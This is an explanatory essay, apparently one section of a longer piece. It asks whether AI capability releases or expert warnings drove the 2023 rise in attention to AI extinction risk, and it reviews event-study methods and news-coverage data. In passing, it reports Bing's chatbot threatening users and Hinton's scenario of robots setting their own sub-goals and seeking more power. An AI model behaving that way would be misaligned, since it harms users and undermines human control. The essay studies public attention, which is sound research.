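# Capability releases and expert warnings as drivers of attention to AI risk in 2023

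## What happened in the spring of 2023, and in what order?

Public attention to the dangers of artificial intelligence rose sharply between March and June 2023. Newspapers, broadcasters and politicians began to take seriously the idea that AI might one day cause human extinction, which had mostly occupied specialists until then. Most accounts credit four events. On 14 March the San Francisco company OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that outperformed its predecessors by a wide margin. At the end of the month an open letter asked AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. On 1 May the public learned that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's chatbots, had left Google and was warning about the technology. On 30 May Hinton, the heads of three leading AI companies and several hundred others signed a one-sentence statement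 about the risk of extinction from AI.

The worry was much older. The notes to the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter of that March, list Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), which both argue that people might be unable to control a machine that was more capable than they were and had aims its makers never intended. Eminent people had also put their names to such a worry before. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, counts more than 5,000 leading scientists among the signatories of the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of commitments from 2017 on developing AI with care. Anyone who credits the warnings of 2023 with the rise in attention therefore has to explain why the earlier warnings did not produce a similar rise.

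### Terms

A capability release is the public launch of an AI system, such as GPT-4, that can visibly do more than earlier ones. An elite endorsement is a public statement of concern by people whose standing gives it weight, as when Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), signed the March letter. "Elite" describes the speaker's standing, not whether the speaker is right.

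Attention means how much people publish, read or search about a subject, whatever they think of it, so a reader who looks up a warning to mock it adds as much as a frightened one. Concern means how worried people say they are in polls. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cites a recent poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. People can read a great deal about AI without becoming more worried.

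A trigger is the event that someone claims caused a rise in attention or concern. For example, calling Hinton's departure the trigger of the coverage in May means claiming that there would have been less coverage if he had retired quietly.

An availability cascade is a self-reinforcing process in which people find a risk more plausible the more they hear about it, and talk about it more as they find it more plausible. Suppose an editor runs a story on AI and extinction because a rival paper has done so. Readers who have now met the idea several times find it less outlandish and mention it to friends. The editor sees how many people read the piece and orders another, though nobody involved has learned anything new about AI.

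### From ChatGPT to GPT-4

The sequence starts on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT as a free research preview, hoping to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses (OpenAI, 2022). According to an account reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, many employees did not notice the launch, and those who bet on the number of first-week users guessed 100,000 at most. OpenAI's president then announced on Twitter that the tool had reached a million users within five days. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Goudarzi (2023) dated the growth of concern about language and image models from this launch. If she is right, concern was already growing before any of the four famous events, and some of the spring's rise would have happened without them.

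GPT-4 followed 104 days later, on 14 March (Willison, 2023). The headline result in OpenAI's *GPT-4* was a score around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10 percent. The company also admitted that the model still invented facts and made reasoning errors, and that in casual conversation the difference from GPT-3.5 "can be subtle".

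Access to GPT-4 was limited. Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use it up to a cap, developers had to join a waiting list, and OpenAI was testing image input with a single partner. Anybody had been able to open ChatGPT in a browser when it was released, but most people who heard about GPT-4 that day could not try it and learned about it largely from exam scores and other people's reports.

The announcement of this release, the clearest in the sequence, also included a mild warning about risk and did not mention extinction. OpenAI had asked more than 50 experts, in fields including biological risk, cybersecurity and AI alignment (the problem of getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend), to attack the model and look for dangerous behaviour.

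### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn helped to found, gives 22 March as the publication date of its open letter, but the press and the public learned of it a week later. Zach Stein-Perlman shared it on a discussion forum in *FLI open letter* (2023) at 04:04 on 29 March. If that is universal time, it was a few minutes past midnight in New York and still the evening of the 28th in California, which would explain why some chronologies give the 28th. In Manila, the Inquirer published *Musk, experts urge pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4* (2023) at 2:45 that afternoon, or 2:45 a.m. in New York. *Fortune* published Kahn's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023) at 6:34 a.m. Eastern time. Mila, Bengio's institute, also dates his signing to the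 29th in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

The week between 22 and 29 March matters for measuring the letter's effect. GPT-4 came out on 14 March. If an analyst measures the effect from the 22nd, only eight days of attention can be attributed to GPT-4 alone, and the letter is credited with attention from a week when hardly anyone outside the institute can have read it. Measuring from the 29th leaves fifteen days.

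The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to check. Work on existing systems could continue. The letter also asked policymakers for new regulators, tracking of large computing resources, watermarks for synthetic content and liability for harm, among other measures.

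The letter argues from both near and distant dangers. It poses four questions, which concern propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the loss of control of civilisation. The word "extinction" does not occur in the body of the letter. A count of news stories about the letter therefore includes some coverage of misinformation and jobs. It also includes coverage of GPT-4, because the letter's demand cannot be explained without naming that model.

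The early signatories included Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. It is less clear how many others signed, and when. Press reports on 29 March gave more than 1,000 or 1,100 names. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave more than 1,800 for 31 March, but the institute claimed over 30,000 in its newsletter of the same date, close to the 31,810 it displayed in 2026. Anyone could fill in the form, so the institute may have been counting names it had not yet checked.

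Critics responded within hours, which added to the coverage. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and doubted that anyone could carry it out without government enforcement. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected that the letter fed the hype about AI and drew attention away from harms that were already occurring. The institute had cited one of Bender's papers in support, and she replied that the paper's warnings had never been about AI that was too powerful. By that Friday, four experts had told Reuters they were concerned that the letter cited their work.

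### Hinton leaves Google

*The New York Times* first reported Hinton's departure on Monday 1 May, in an interview with its reporter Cade Metz. Other outlets covered it within hours. Fortune (2023) highlighted his regret over his life's work and his fear that nobody could keep "bad actors" from using AI for bad things.

Hinton, who was 75, told the BBC that his age had played into his decision to leave Google, though many headlines said he had quit over the dangers of AI. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* describes the job as part-time, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* reports Google's confirmation that he had retired after ten years overseeing its research team in Toronto. To correct the impression that he had left in order to criticise Google, Hinton wrote on Twitter that Monday that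 he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly" (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023).

Hinton's warning was more specific than the letter's. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he said that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, as far as he could tell, but might be soon, because many copies of one digital model can each learn something different and share it at once, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had learned. In his worst case, somebody like Vladimir Putin lets robots set their own sub-goals and the robots conclude that they need more power. He did not support a halt, because he expected far more benefit than risk in the shorter term and thought China would take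 a big lead if the United States stopped.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..." Goudarzi reported more than 350 signatories that day.

The signatories included the heads of the most prominent AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton, Bengio, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, also signed, as did Russell and Peter Norvig, who together wrote the standard textbook on AI. The center noted that leaders from Meta had not signed. It had confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, which avoided the kind of confusion that surrounded the signature count in March.

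This coalition was possible because the May statement was a single sentence that did not call on anyone to stop anything. The March letter had called on companies to pause, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Google made no immediate comment when it appeared. Hinton, who opposed a pause, could sign the May statement beside Bengio, who had called for one. Bender found the company heads' signatures suspicious. She described the statement as the industry shouting about a monster to distract people from its own practices, such as data theft and energy use.

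The Center for AI Safety presented its one-sentence statement as an affirmation of "growing public sentiment" and cited the poll with the 61 percent figure as evidence. By the center's own account, considerable public concern existed before the statement, so the statement cannot have caused it. The poll does not show when that concern arose or what caused it.

### What else happened

Other news fell between these four events, and some of it fell very close to them.

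| Date (2023) | Event | Distance from the nearest of the four |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Microsoft announces a version of its search engine Bing with a chatbot; by mid-month users are publishing exchanges in which it threatens them or professes love | 35 days before GPT-4 |
| 29 March | *Time* publishes an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who wants AI development shut down altogether | Same day as the first press reports of the pause letter |
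| 4 May | Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House | 3 days after the news about Hinton |
| 16 May | Altman testifies before a subcommittee of the US Senate and asks for regulation of AI | 14 days before the extinction statement |
| 14 June | The European Parliament adopts its position on the EU's AI Act | 15 days after the extinction statement |

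Daily data cannot separate the effects of Yudkowsky's essay and the pause letter, and weekly data cannot separate those of Hinton's interview and the White House meeting. The longest gap between listed events is the 33 days from 29 March to the news about Hinton. From the start of May to mid-June, events were never more than 15 days apart, so a rise in attention in May is harder to attribute to a single cause than a rise in late March.

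### Who or what did it?

The releases explain why people read about AI more easily than they explain why people feared it could end humanity. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came before the warnings, and a million people had tried ChatGPT before most of them had heard of any open letter. The warnings also referred to the products. The March letter used GPT-4 as its benchmark, and Hinton told the BBC that GPT-4 eclipsed any person in general knowledge. This could mean that the signatories were reacting to the same releases as everyone else, and that the public would have become alarmed at much the same pace without the letters. But a bar exam score does not by itself suggest human extinction, and OpenAI's announcement did not make that connection for its readers.

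Others credit the endorsements for the attention to AI risk. Few people can judge whether a language model is a step towards catastrophe, so it is reasonable for them to take notice when a scientist of Hinton's standing leaves a company and says he is worried, or when the people selling the technology list its risks alongside nuclear war. But this does not easily explain why earlier endorsements drew less attention. Musk had been outspoken about runaway AI long before he signed the open letter in March 2023, and thousands of scientists had endorsed the Asilomar principles. If the endorsers' standing were enough on its own, there should have been a similar wave of attention in 2017.

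It is also possible that the releases raised attention to AI in general and the endorsements turned some of that attention towards extinction. A stronger version is that the two worked only in combination, because few people take warnings about powerful machines seriously until they have seen a machine do something impressive, and few are frightened by an impressive machine until someone they trust tells them to worry.

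If the releases drove attention to AI risk, coverage and searches about it should have climbed between 14 and 29 March, before the letter was news, and the later endorsements should have added little. If the endorsements drove it, coverage and searches in that fortnight should have looked much as they did in the weeks before, then jumped at the end of March, the start of May and the end of May. If the releases raised interest in AI generally and the endorsements raised interest in extinction, there should have been an early rise across all AI topics and a later one confined to extinction.

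## How can one tell which event moved attention?

Each of those predictions compares what people published, read or searched for after an event with what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe a spring of 2023 without GPT-4 or without the pause letter, so an analyst has to estimate what would have happened, and much of her answer depends on how she makes that estimate.

The usual tool is the event study, which economists developed to measure how much a piece of news changes the value of a company. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traces it back to a 1933 paper on stock splits. For attention the steps would be these:

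1. Choose a measure, such as the number of articles about AI that newspapers publish each week, and an event window, meaning the days or weeks in which the event gets the credit for any change.
2. Estimate the baseline, the level the measure would have reached anyway, from a period that ends before the window opens. If the event's own weeks went into the estimate, they would raise the baseline and hide part of the effect.
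3. Subtract the baseline from the observed figure for each day or week.
4. Add up the differences (the excess) over the window.

MacKinlay tested the method on 600 earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. He estimated each baseline from 250 trading days and examined the period from 20 trading days before the announcement to 20 after it. When earnings beat the forecast by more than 2.5 percent, the share price rose on average 0.97 percent more than expected on the day of the announcement. It had already gained about 1 percent over the previous 20 days, because investors had partly anticipated the good news. So a rise before the official date does not prove that an event was irrelevant.

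Share prices suit the method because traders react to news almost at once. Editors and readers react more slowly, and a magazine may need two weeks to publish a feature on an open letter. Studies of attention therefore need longer windows, which makes the choice of baseline matter more.

### A worked example

In an invented example, newspapers publish 100 articles a week about AI, and the number has been growing by 10 percent a week. After an event, they publish 160, 130 and 125 articles in the next three weeks.

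| Week after the event | Observed | Growing baseline | Excess | Flat baseline | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 110 | 50 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 130 | 121 | 9 | 100 | 30 |
| 3 | 125 | 133 | −8 | 100 | 25 |
| Total | 415 | 364 | 51 | 300 | 115 |

An analyst who assumes that coverage would have stayed at 100 without the event attributes 115 extra articles to it. Allowing for growth that would have happened anyway reduces the estimate to 51. The two estimates are close after one week (60 and 50), but the gap widens with each week included.

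The growth rate matters just as much. At 5 percent a week the excess would be 84 articles, and at 15 percent it would be 16. The minus 8 in the third week may have arisen because the event led editors to print early what they would have printed later, or because growth was slowing and the baseline is too high. Coverage can't grow by 10 percent a week for long, since a year at that rate would multiply it by about 140.

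Attention to AI was already growing before the spring of 2023. *How popular is ChatGPT?*, by the research group AI Impacts, found that global searches about AI had roughly tripled in less than a year after OpenAI announced the beta of its image generator DALL-E 2. Searches about AI alignment had roughly quadrupled in two years, and by eye it was unclear whether DALL-E 2 or ChatGPT had affected them. Spread evenly over a year, a tripling is only about 2 percent a week, which would barely change the result of a three-week window. But if most of the growth came after ChatGPT, the rate going into March was much higher, and a baseline averaged over the whole year would be too low.

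Public health researchers often estimate the baseline by regression. In *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) fit separate terms for the trend before an event, the jump in level at the event and the change in trend afterwards. Their example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places in January 2005, after which hospital admissions for acute coronary events fell by 11 percent. They recommend that researchers decide before seeing the results whether they expect a jump in level, a change in trend or a temporary change, because researchers who choose the best-fitting shape afterwards are more likely to mistake a random fluctuation for an effect.

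The list of candidate events needs the same care. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. It assumed that, without outside influence, the share of posts on a given topic would stay roughly constant, and it allowed the trend to change only at the dates of twelve OpenAI model releases. That is reasonable for a study of how people use the product, and the paper makes no formal causal claim. But the same design could not be used to compare releases with warnings, because its list of events includes no open letters. The paper also averaged the data over 30 days, which would make it hard to separate the effect of GPT-4 from that of a letter that reached the press 15 days later.

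### Three events in fifteen days

GPT-4 launched on Tuesday 14 March. Only 15 days later, on Wednesday 29 March, the press reported the pause letter and *Time* published Yudkowsky's essay. The weekly roundup *AI 6 Agents of Change* named the letter and the essay as the big events of the previous week and said people had already had a few weeks to get used to GPT-4.

In weekly data that run from Sunday to Saturday, only one full week (19 to 25 March) separates GPT-4's launch from the letter. If an analyst uses two-week windows and dates the letter to 22 March, as the institute does, the windows overlap by six days and she counts the articles from those days twice. Dating the letter to 29 March removes the overlap, but the two weeks before it are still in the aftermath of GPT-4's launch, so she has no undisturbed weeks nearby from which to estimate a baseline.

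In another invented example, three defensible baselines can give very different estimates of the letter's excess coverage. Weekly coverage is 100 before GPT-4, 200 and then 150 in the two weeks after it, and 180 in the week of the letter. The letter's week has an excess of 80 over the level before GPT-4, but only 30 over the previous week. If GPT-4's extra coverage was halving every week, from 100 to 50 to 25, the baseline for the letter's week is 125 and the excess is 55.

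Lopez Bernal and colleagues treat other events at around the same time as a special class of confounder, and suggest adding a control series that the event could not have affected, or comparing places where it happened at different dates. Neither helps much here, because the letter went online for everybody at once and it is hard to think of a series that GPT-4 would have moved but the letter would not. According to Rosenkranz (2022), in *Estimating Event Studies When Units Experience Multiple Events*, the standard comparison identifies an average effect only if each person, firm or town experiences at most one event, and he proposes an estimator for cases with several. Sandler and Sandler have used simulations to study the same problem. But such methods rely on many units that experience events at different times, and spring 2023 offers only a single sequence of events.

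There were also very few events. MacKinlay warns that tests on a single event are unlikely to be useful. By his calculations, if the true effect is as large as one standard deviation of the ordinary fluctuations, a conventional test detects it 17 percent of the time with one event and 52 percent of the time with four. A jump several times larger than the ordinary fluctuations would be visible even with one event. Pooling the four famous events of 2023 would make smaller effects easier to detect, but it would only show whether such events raise attention on average, not which of them did.

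An easy safeguard is to repeat the calculation on dates when nothing happened. Miller (2023), in *An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models*, recommends looking at the "effects" that a model finds before the event, which serve as a placebo test. Cohn, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Past is Prologue*, found that when other events happen at the same time, share-price tests meant to give false alarms 1 percent of the time can give them nearly 50 percent of the time. They recommend judging a result against the distribution of results from before the event. For the letter, that would mean computing the excess for every ordinary Wednesday of the previous months and counting how many come close to the excess on 29 March. This guards against mistaking noise for an effect, but it cannot show how much of a real jump came from the letter and how much from the essay.

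### What daily data and narrower search terms can repair

Daily data make effects much easier to detect. MacKinlay calculated how often a test on 50 companies would detect an abnormal return of 1 percent: 94 percent of the time with daily data, 35 percent with weekly data and 12 percent with monthly data. For 2023, daily data also let an analyst follow attention through the two weeks after GPT-4's release and see whether it jumps when the letter appears. Some chronologies date the letter to 28 March and others to the 29th, so a two-day window, MacKinlay's usual remedy for an uncertain date, is enough. The analyst should compare Wednesdays with other Wednesdays, because newspapers and their readers behave differently at weekends.

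Daily data cannot separate the effects of the letter and the essay, because both reached the public on the same day. An analyst can instead count articles that mention Yudkowsky and articles that mention a six-month pause. This identifies an article's subject fairly well but measures an event's effect less well, partly because many articles mention both. Also, a phrase that nobody used before the letter has a baseline of zero, so its entire count registers as excess attention. That count would be large even if readers had only switched from other articles about AI and total attention had not changed.

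Search interest in narrow terms can also change for no apparent reason. The forum post *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June* describes how Google Trends scores for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August and returned to their earlier trend on 2 August. These scores measure relative interest, not numbers of searches. One suggested cause was a consultation on the EU's AI Act, but it opened a day after the rise and its length did not fit the date of the drop. The sudden rise and drop look more like a change in what Google was counting than a change in public interest, though the post does not establish that. If a famous open letter had appeared on 5 June, many people would have credited it with the rise.

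Even with perfect data, if the letter attracted attention only because GPT-4 had come first, there is no correct way to split the resulting attention between them. Subtracting a baseline gives the letter's effect after GPT-4's release, but not the effect a letter would have had a year earlier.

### The shape of a peak

One can look at how attention rose and fell, rather than how high it rose. Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function of a social system*, introduce the idea with two search terms. Searches for "tsunami" jumped after the disaster of 26 December 2004 and then declined slowly. Searches for "Harry Potter movie" climbed for some time before a film's release and fell almost symmetrically after it. They interpret the sudden peak as a sign of an outside shock and the gradual build-up as a sign of word of mouth.

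They tested this on the daily views of nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months. In their model, the rate of views at time t is

$$\lambda(t) = V(t) + \sum_{t_i \le t} \mu_i \, \phi(t - t_i)$$

V(t) stands for views that come from outside, for instance because a newspaper mentions the video. The sum adds the views that earlier viewers caused. The person who watched at time t_i brings in μ_i others, who watch after a delay. Most react quickly and a few much later, so the delays follow $\phi(t) \sim 1/t^{1+\theta}$, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The smaller θ is, the longer people go on reacting.

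The average of μ, the number of new viewers each viewer brings in, determines how far a video spreads. If the average is 0.5, a thousand outside views lead to two thousand views in total. If it is 0.9, they lead to ten thousand. As the average approaches one, the chain of views takes much longer to die out.

| Type of burst | Before the peak | Decay after the peak | Exponent if θ = 0.4 | Views on day 10, if day 1 is 100 |
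|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shock, little sharing | No build-up | $1/t^{1+\theta}$ | 1.4 | 4 |
| Outside shock, much sharing | No build-up | $1/t^{1-\theta}$ | 0.6 | 25 |
| Word of mouth | Gradual build-up | $1/t^{1-2\theta}$ | 0.2 | 63 |

About 90 percent of the videos had little activity or fluctuated at random. Crane and Sornette sorted the remaining videos, roughly half a million, by the share of all views that fell on the busiest day: at least 80 percent for shocks with little sharing, 20 to 80 percent for shocks with much sharing, and at most 20 percent for word of mouth. The most common exponents in these groups were about 1.4, 0.6 and 0.2 respectively, and a single value, θ = 0.4 ± 0.1, can explain all three. The sorting guarantees part of this pattern, because a video with nearly all its views on one day must have declined quickly, but it does not guarantee that a single θ fits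 all the groups.

For the pause letter, a sudden peak in attention at the end of March that had almost vanished ten days later would mean that people read the news coverage but few passed it on. A sudden peak followed by a slow decline would mean that the letter started a self-sustaining conversation, which is what it means to say that it triggered an availability cascade. A steady climb through the second half of March would suggest that alarm was already spreading from person to person and that the letter came near the peak.

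There is some reason to think the laws carry over from videos to news. *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises* describes how Johansen and Sornette tracked downloads of their own papers after a newspaper printed the web address. The downloads declined with an exponent of 0.58 ± 0.03, close to the 0.6 of a shock with much sharing. But a later measurement gave an exponent near 1, so either θ varies from case to case or people do not always share so much. Media attention may also have its own signature. *New Power Law Signature of Media Exposure in Human Response Waiting Time Distributions* (2009) examines whether bursts in the YouTube data that declined with an exponent of 2.5, much faster than any in the table, were associated with heavy news coverage.

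Mitchell and Cates (2009), in *Hawkes process as a model of social interactions*, tested the method on simulated videos whose type they knew. Once they had chosen a suitable cut-off, they could classify every simulated video correctly by the share of its views that fell on the busiest day, but they tested only outside shocks. The exponents were less reliable. Exponents from real videos varied far more than the model could explain, and even in the simulations an exponent fitted to a single series could be far off if the tail had few views. Mitchell and Cates recommend averaging many series of the same type, which is impossible for an event that happened once.

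In 2023, a run of outside shocks could look like word of mouth. The news about Hinton, the White House meeting, Altman's testimony and the extinction statement all fell within 30 days, and on a weekly chart the four jumps could pass for a gradual build-up. Anticipation can also produce a build-up, as with the Harry Potter film, whose opening date everyone knew. The sorting rule fails too when a subject is always in the news. If newspapers print 100 articles on AI every day for three months, except for one day with 500, that day accounts for about 5 percent of the total. The rule would then classify an obvious outside shock as word of mouth unless the analyst first subtracted a baseline. *Classification of endogenous and exogenous bursts in collective emotions based on Weibo* (Wu, Sano and colleagues, 2022) offers a newer way to sort social media bursts into internal and external ones without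 assuming a fixed formula for the decay.

The short gaps between events also bias the shape test toward slower declines. In Mitchell and Cates's simulations, shocks with little sharing declined slowly at first and reached their steeper slope only later, so fitting the whole decline gave an exponent of about 1 instead of 1.4. The letter reached the press only 15 days after GPT-4's release, so an analyst who fitted a curve to those days would probably find too slow a decline and overestimate how much people were passing the news on.

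## Which events moved news coverage?

"News coverage" can mean the number of articles about AI, the number about its dangers, or engagement (the likes, shares and comments that articles get on social media). The *New York Times* interview with Hinton added one article to each of the first two counts and drew tens of thousands of reactions. Editors control how many articles appear, but not how often readers share them. In 2023, the number of articles began rising steeply months before the story that drew the most engagement.

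### Articles about AI

News coverage of AI had grown greatly before any of the four events. Karanouh (2023), in *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges*, collected headlines about AI and ChatGPT from 100 popular outlets, most of them American or European, and counted 748 in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023. The daily average rose from about 24 to 97, or roughly 17 percent a week, before GPT-4 came out in mid-March.

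With growth this fast, any estimate of GPT-4's effect depends heavily on the baseline. A flat baseline at February's level would overstate the effect. Extending the winter trend would probably understate it, because at 17 percent growth a week the same 100 outlets would have been running more than 900 such headlines a day by the end of May. Karanouh's collection covers the two weeks after GPT-4's release but can't show the letter's effect, because it ends on 29 March, the day the letter reached the press.

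The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, found similar timing in Media Cloud, a database of online news. The *Columbia Journalism Review* article *How the media is covering ChatGPT* reports that news sites noticed the chatbot early but only began covering it heavily in January and February. Around then, BuzzFeed announced that it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft put a chatbot into Bing, and Google announced its rival, Bard. About six months after ChatGPT's launch, chatbots were getting as much coverage as Bitcoin had in 2021, when its price peaked, and far more than virtual reality or deepfakes. Bitcoin had taken more than a decade to reach that level. The chatbot coverage included stories of every kind, a great many of them about business. On television, the business channels gave ChatGPT more time than the cable news channels did, and CNBC gave it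 the most.

*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides weekly counts from a set of 24,827 English-language articles about language models from January 2018 to November 2023. Software grouped the articles into 100 clusters by meaning, and two of the authors independently assigned each cluster to one of ten topics. Articles on corporate technological development spiked in the weeks of 12 and 19 February 2023. Xian and colleagues link the spikes to Google's announcement of Bard on 6 February and Microsoft's launch of the new Bing a day later.

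GPT-4 belongs to the same topic, and the paper mentions no spike for it. The paper gives examples rather than a full list of peaks, so GPT-4 may well have produced a smaller one. But if the most famous release of the spring had caused the year's biggest jump in stories about technology companies, it would have been the obvious example to choose.

The way they selected articles probably also favoured releases over warnings. They searched for the names of language models and the phrase "large language model", so they would have missed any report on the extinction statement that mentioned neither. About 12 percent of their articles came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which mostly distribute companies' press releases.

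The largest before-and-after comparison covers all four events but does not separate their effects. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examines 5,846 articles that mentioned AI on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, from six months before ChatGPT's launch to six months after it. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it, a little more than sixfold, although the abstract calls the rise tenfold. The later period ends on 31 May 2023, so its average combines the quiet weeks of December with GPT-4, the letter, Hinton's warnings and the first two days of the extinction statement.

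The true rise may have been smaller than sixfold. Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google Search, which may favour recent pages, and only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles in their collection date from before ChatGPT. Either Fox published very little about AI before then or the search missed many of its older stories. They also left out subscription sites, including *The New York Times*, so their collection lacks the interview that broke the news about Hinton.

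### Articles about danger

Counts of AI articles mostly measure coverage of products and companies. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* draws on several studies that found AI coverage to be led by industry and generally positive. The thirty most frequent words in the headlines Karanouh studied include "Google", "Microsoft", "stock" and "launch", but no word for risk, danger or warning. Xian and colleagues used software to rate the tone of articles, and it classed 66 percent as neutral and 28 percent as positive, leaving about 6 percent negative.

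Articles about danger became more common after ChatGPT's launch. Ryazanov and colleagues used software to label the kind of situation described in each sentence that mentioned AI, such as somebody giving a warning or something being at risk. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7 percent before the launch to 44.8 percent after it. Based on the average number of AI articles per month, that is a rise from about 50 such articles a month to about 377. If the share had stayed at 37.7 percent, the monthly number would still have risen to about 317. Roughly four fifths of the increase therefore came from growth in the number of AI articles, and one fifth from the larger share that mentioned danger.

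The tone changed more than these shares suggest. Two people read 200 danger-related sentences from before ChatGPT's release and 200 from after it, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger. One judged that it was in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other in 31 and 67.5 percent. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses, such as fraud, and much from sentences about unspecified threats. Sentences containing a warning roughly tripled as a share of all the labelled material.

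The pause letter and Hinton may have increased the number of warnings by putting the dangers of AI in the news. But four of the six months after ChatGPT's launch had passed before the letter reached the press, and teachers worried about cheating and security experts worried about email fraud could have produced many of the warnings in those months. Ryazanov and colleagues compared the two periods only as wholes, so their figures cannot show whether the warnings multiplied in January or in May.

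In the data that Xian and colleagues assembled, articles about regulation and security, the topic closest to AI risk, surged in the week of 7 May. They suggest that the White House meeting of 4 May might explain this, but Hinton's interview of 1 May is at least as plausible an explanation. Their date of 7 May was a Sunday, as were both of their February dates. If the week began that day, it started six days after the interview and three days after the meeting. If it ended that day, as weeks do by default in the data analysis library pandas, it ran from 1 to 7 May and included both events. The second reading also fits February better, because the first spike would then cover 6 to 12 February, the week of the Bard and Bing announcements.

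On either reading, the surge is the clearest sign in any published count that coverage of AI's risks jumped after one of the four events. It is only weak evidence that Hinton was responsible, because the White House meeting would have produced many stories about regulation by itself. The evidence that the coverage concerned extinction is even weaker, since the topic includes phishing, cybersecurity and the EU's AI Act.

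Swedish newspapers published sharply more debate and opinion articles about AI from January 2023, according to *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024). Most of the growth in articles about risk concerned short-term dangers, while articles about long-term risk rose only modestly. The study found 74 debate and opinion articles about AI published between 2000 and October 2023. Three people read them and recorded whether the core argument concerned a short-term risk, such as bias in facial recognition, or a long-term one, meaning a hypothetical scenario or a threat to humanity's existence. They put 31 in the first group and 11 in the second, and found no argument about risk in the other 32.

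The letter should have had a good chance of changing the debate in Sweden, because Tegmark is Swedish and the national media sometimes consult him. But 11 articles are too few to show when an effect began, and a single mathematician wrote four of them. The articles were also opinion pieces, which editors choose by what they think deserves debate, and news desks may have reacted quite differently. One of the articles on long-term risk, published in *Göteborgs-Posten* on 18 February, more than three weeks before GPT-4 came out, accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette.

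### The missing count

A test of the predictions set out at the start would ideally use a daily or weekly count of 2023 articles that mention AI together with extinction or existential risk, but nobody appears to have published one. Nerlich (2023) came close in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*. On 8 June 2023, she searched the newspaper archive Nexis for articles pairing AI with "existential risk" and found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. She says this discourse exploded in 2023, but she gives only totals for the whole period.

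The choice of search terms would also determine which event looked most important. The extinction statement does not contain the phrase "existential risk", so Nerlich's search would miss a report that quoted the statement without using that phrase elsewhere. A search for "extinction" would catch that report but miss many accounts of the pause letter, whose body does not use the word. A fair count would need both terms, and others such as "wipe out humanity".

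The data for such a count exist. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used GDELT, a database of online news worldwide, to find each day's articles containing any of 40 AI-related terms from January 2022 to October 2024. They compared countries and political leanings rather than dates. Their search returned 921,057 links, of which 178,172 remained after they checked the websites against a list of news outlets, partly to exclude press releases. A daily plot of the raw links would therefore include a good deal that is not journalism. They could download 31,252 of the remaining articles, because the other pages had disappeared or were behind paywalls or sign-up pages.

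| Source | What the source counts | Finest division of time in the results | Last day covered (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karanouh | Headlines about AI and ChatGPT | Month | 29 March |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | Articles that mention AI, and the share that mention danger | Half-year | 31 May |
| Nerlich | Articles pairing AI with "existential risk" | Whole period, with a timeline since 2005 | 8 June |
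| Bruinsma and colleagues | Swedish opinion pieces, by type of risk | Running total | 25 October |
| Xian and colleagues | Articles about language models, by topic | Week | 18 November |

### Risk stories before the letter

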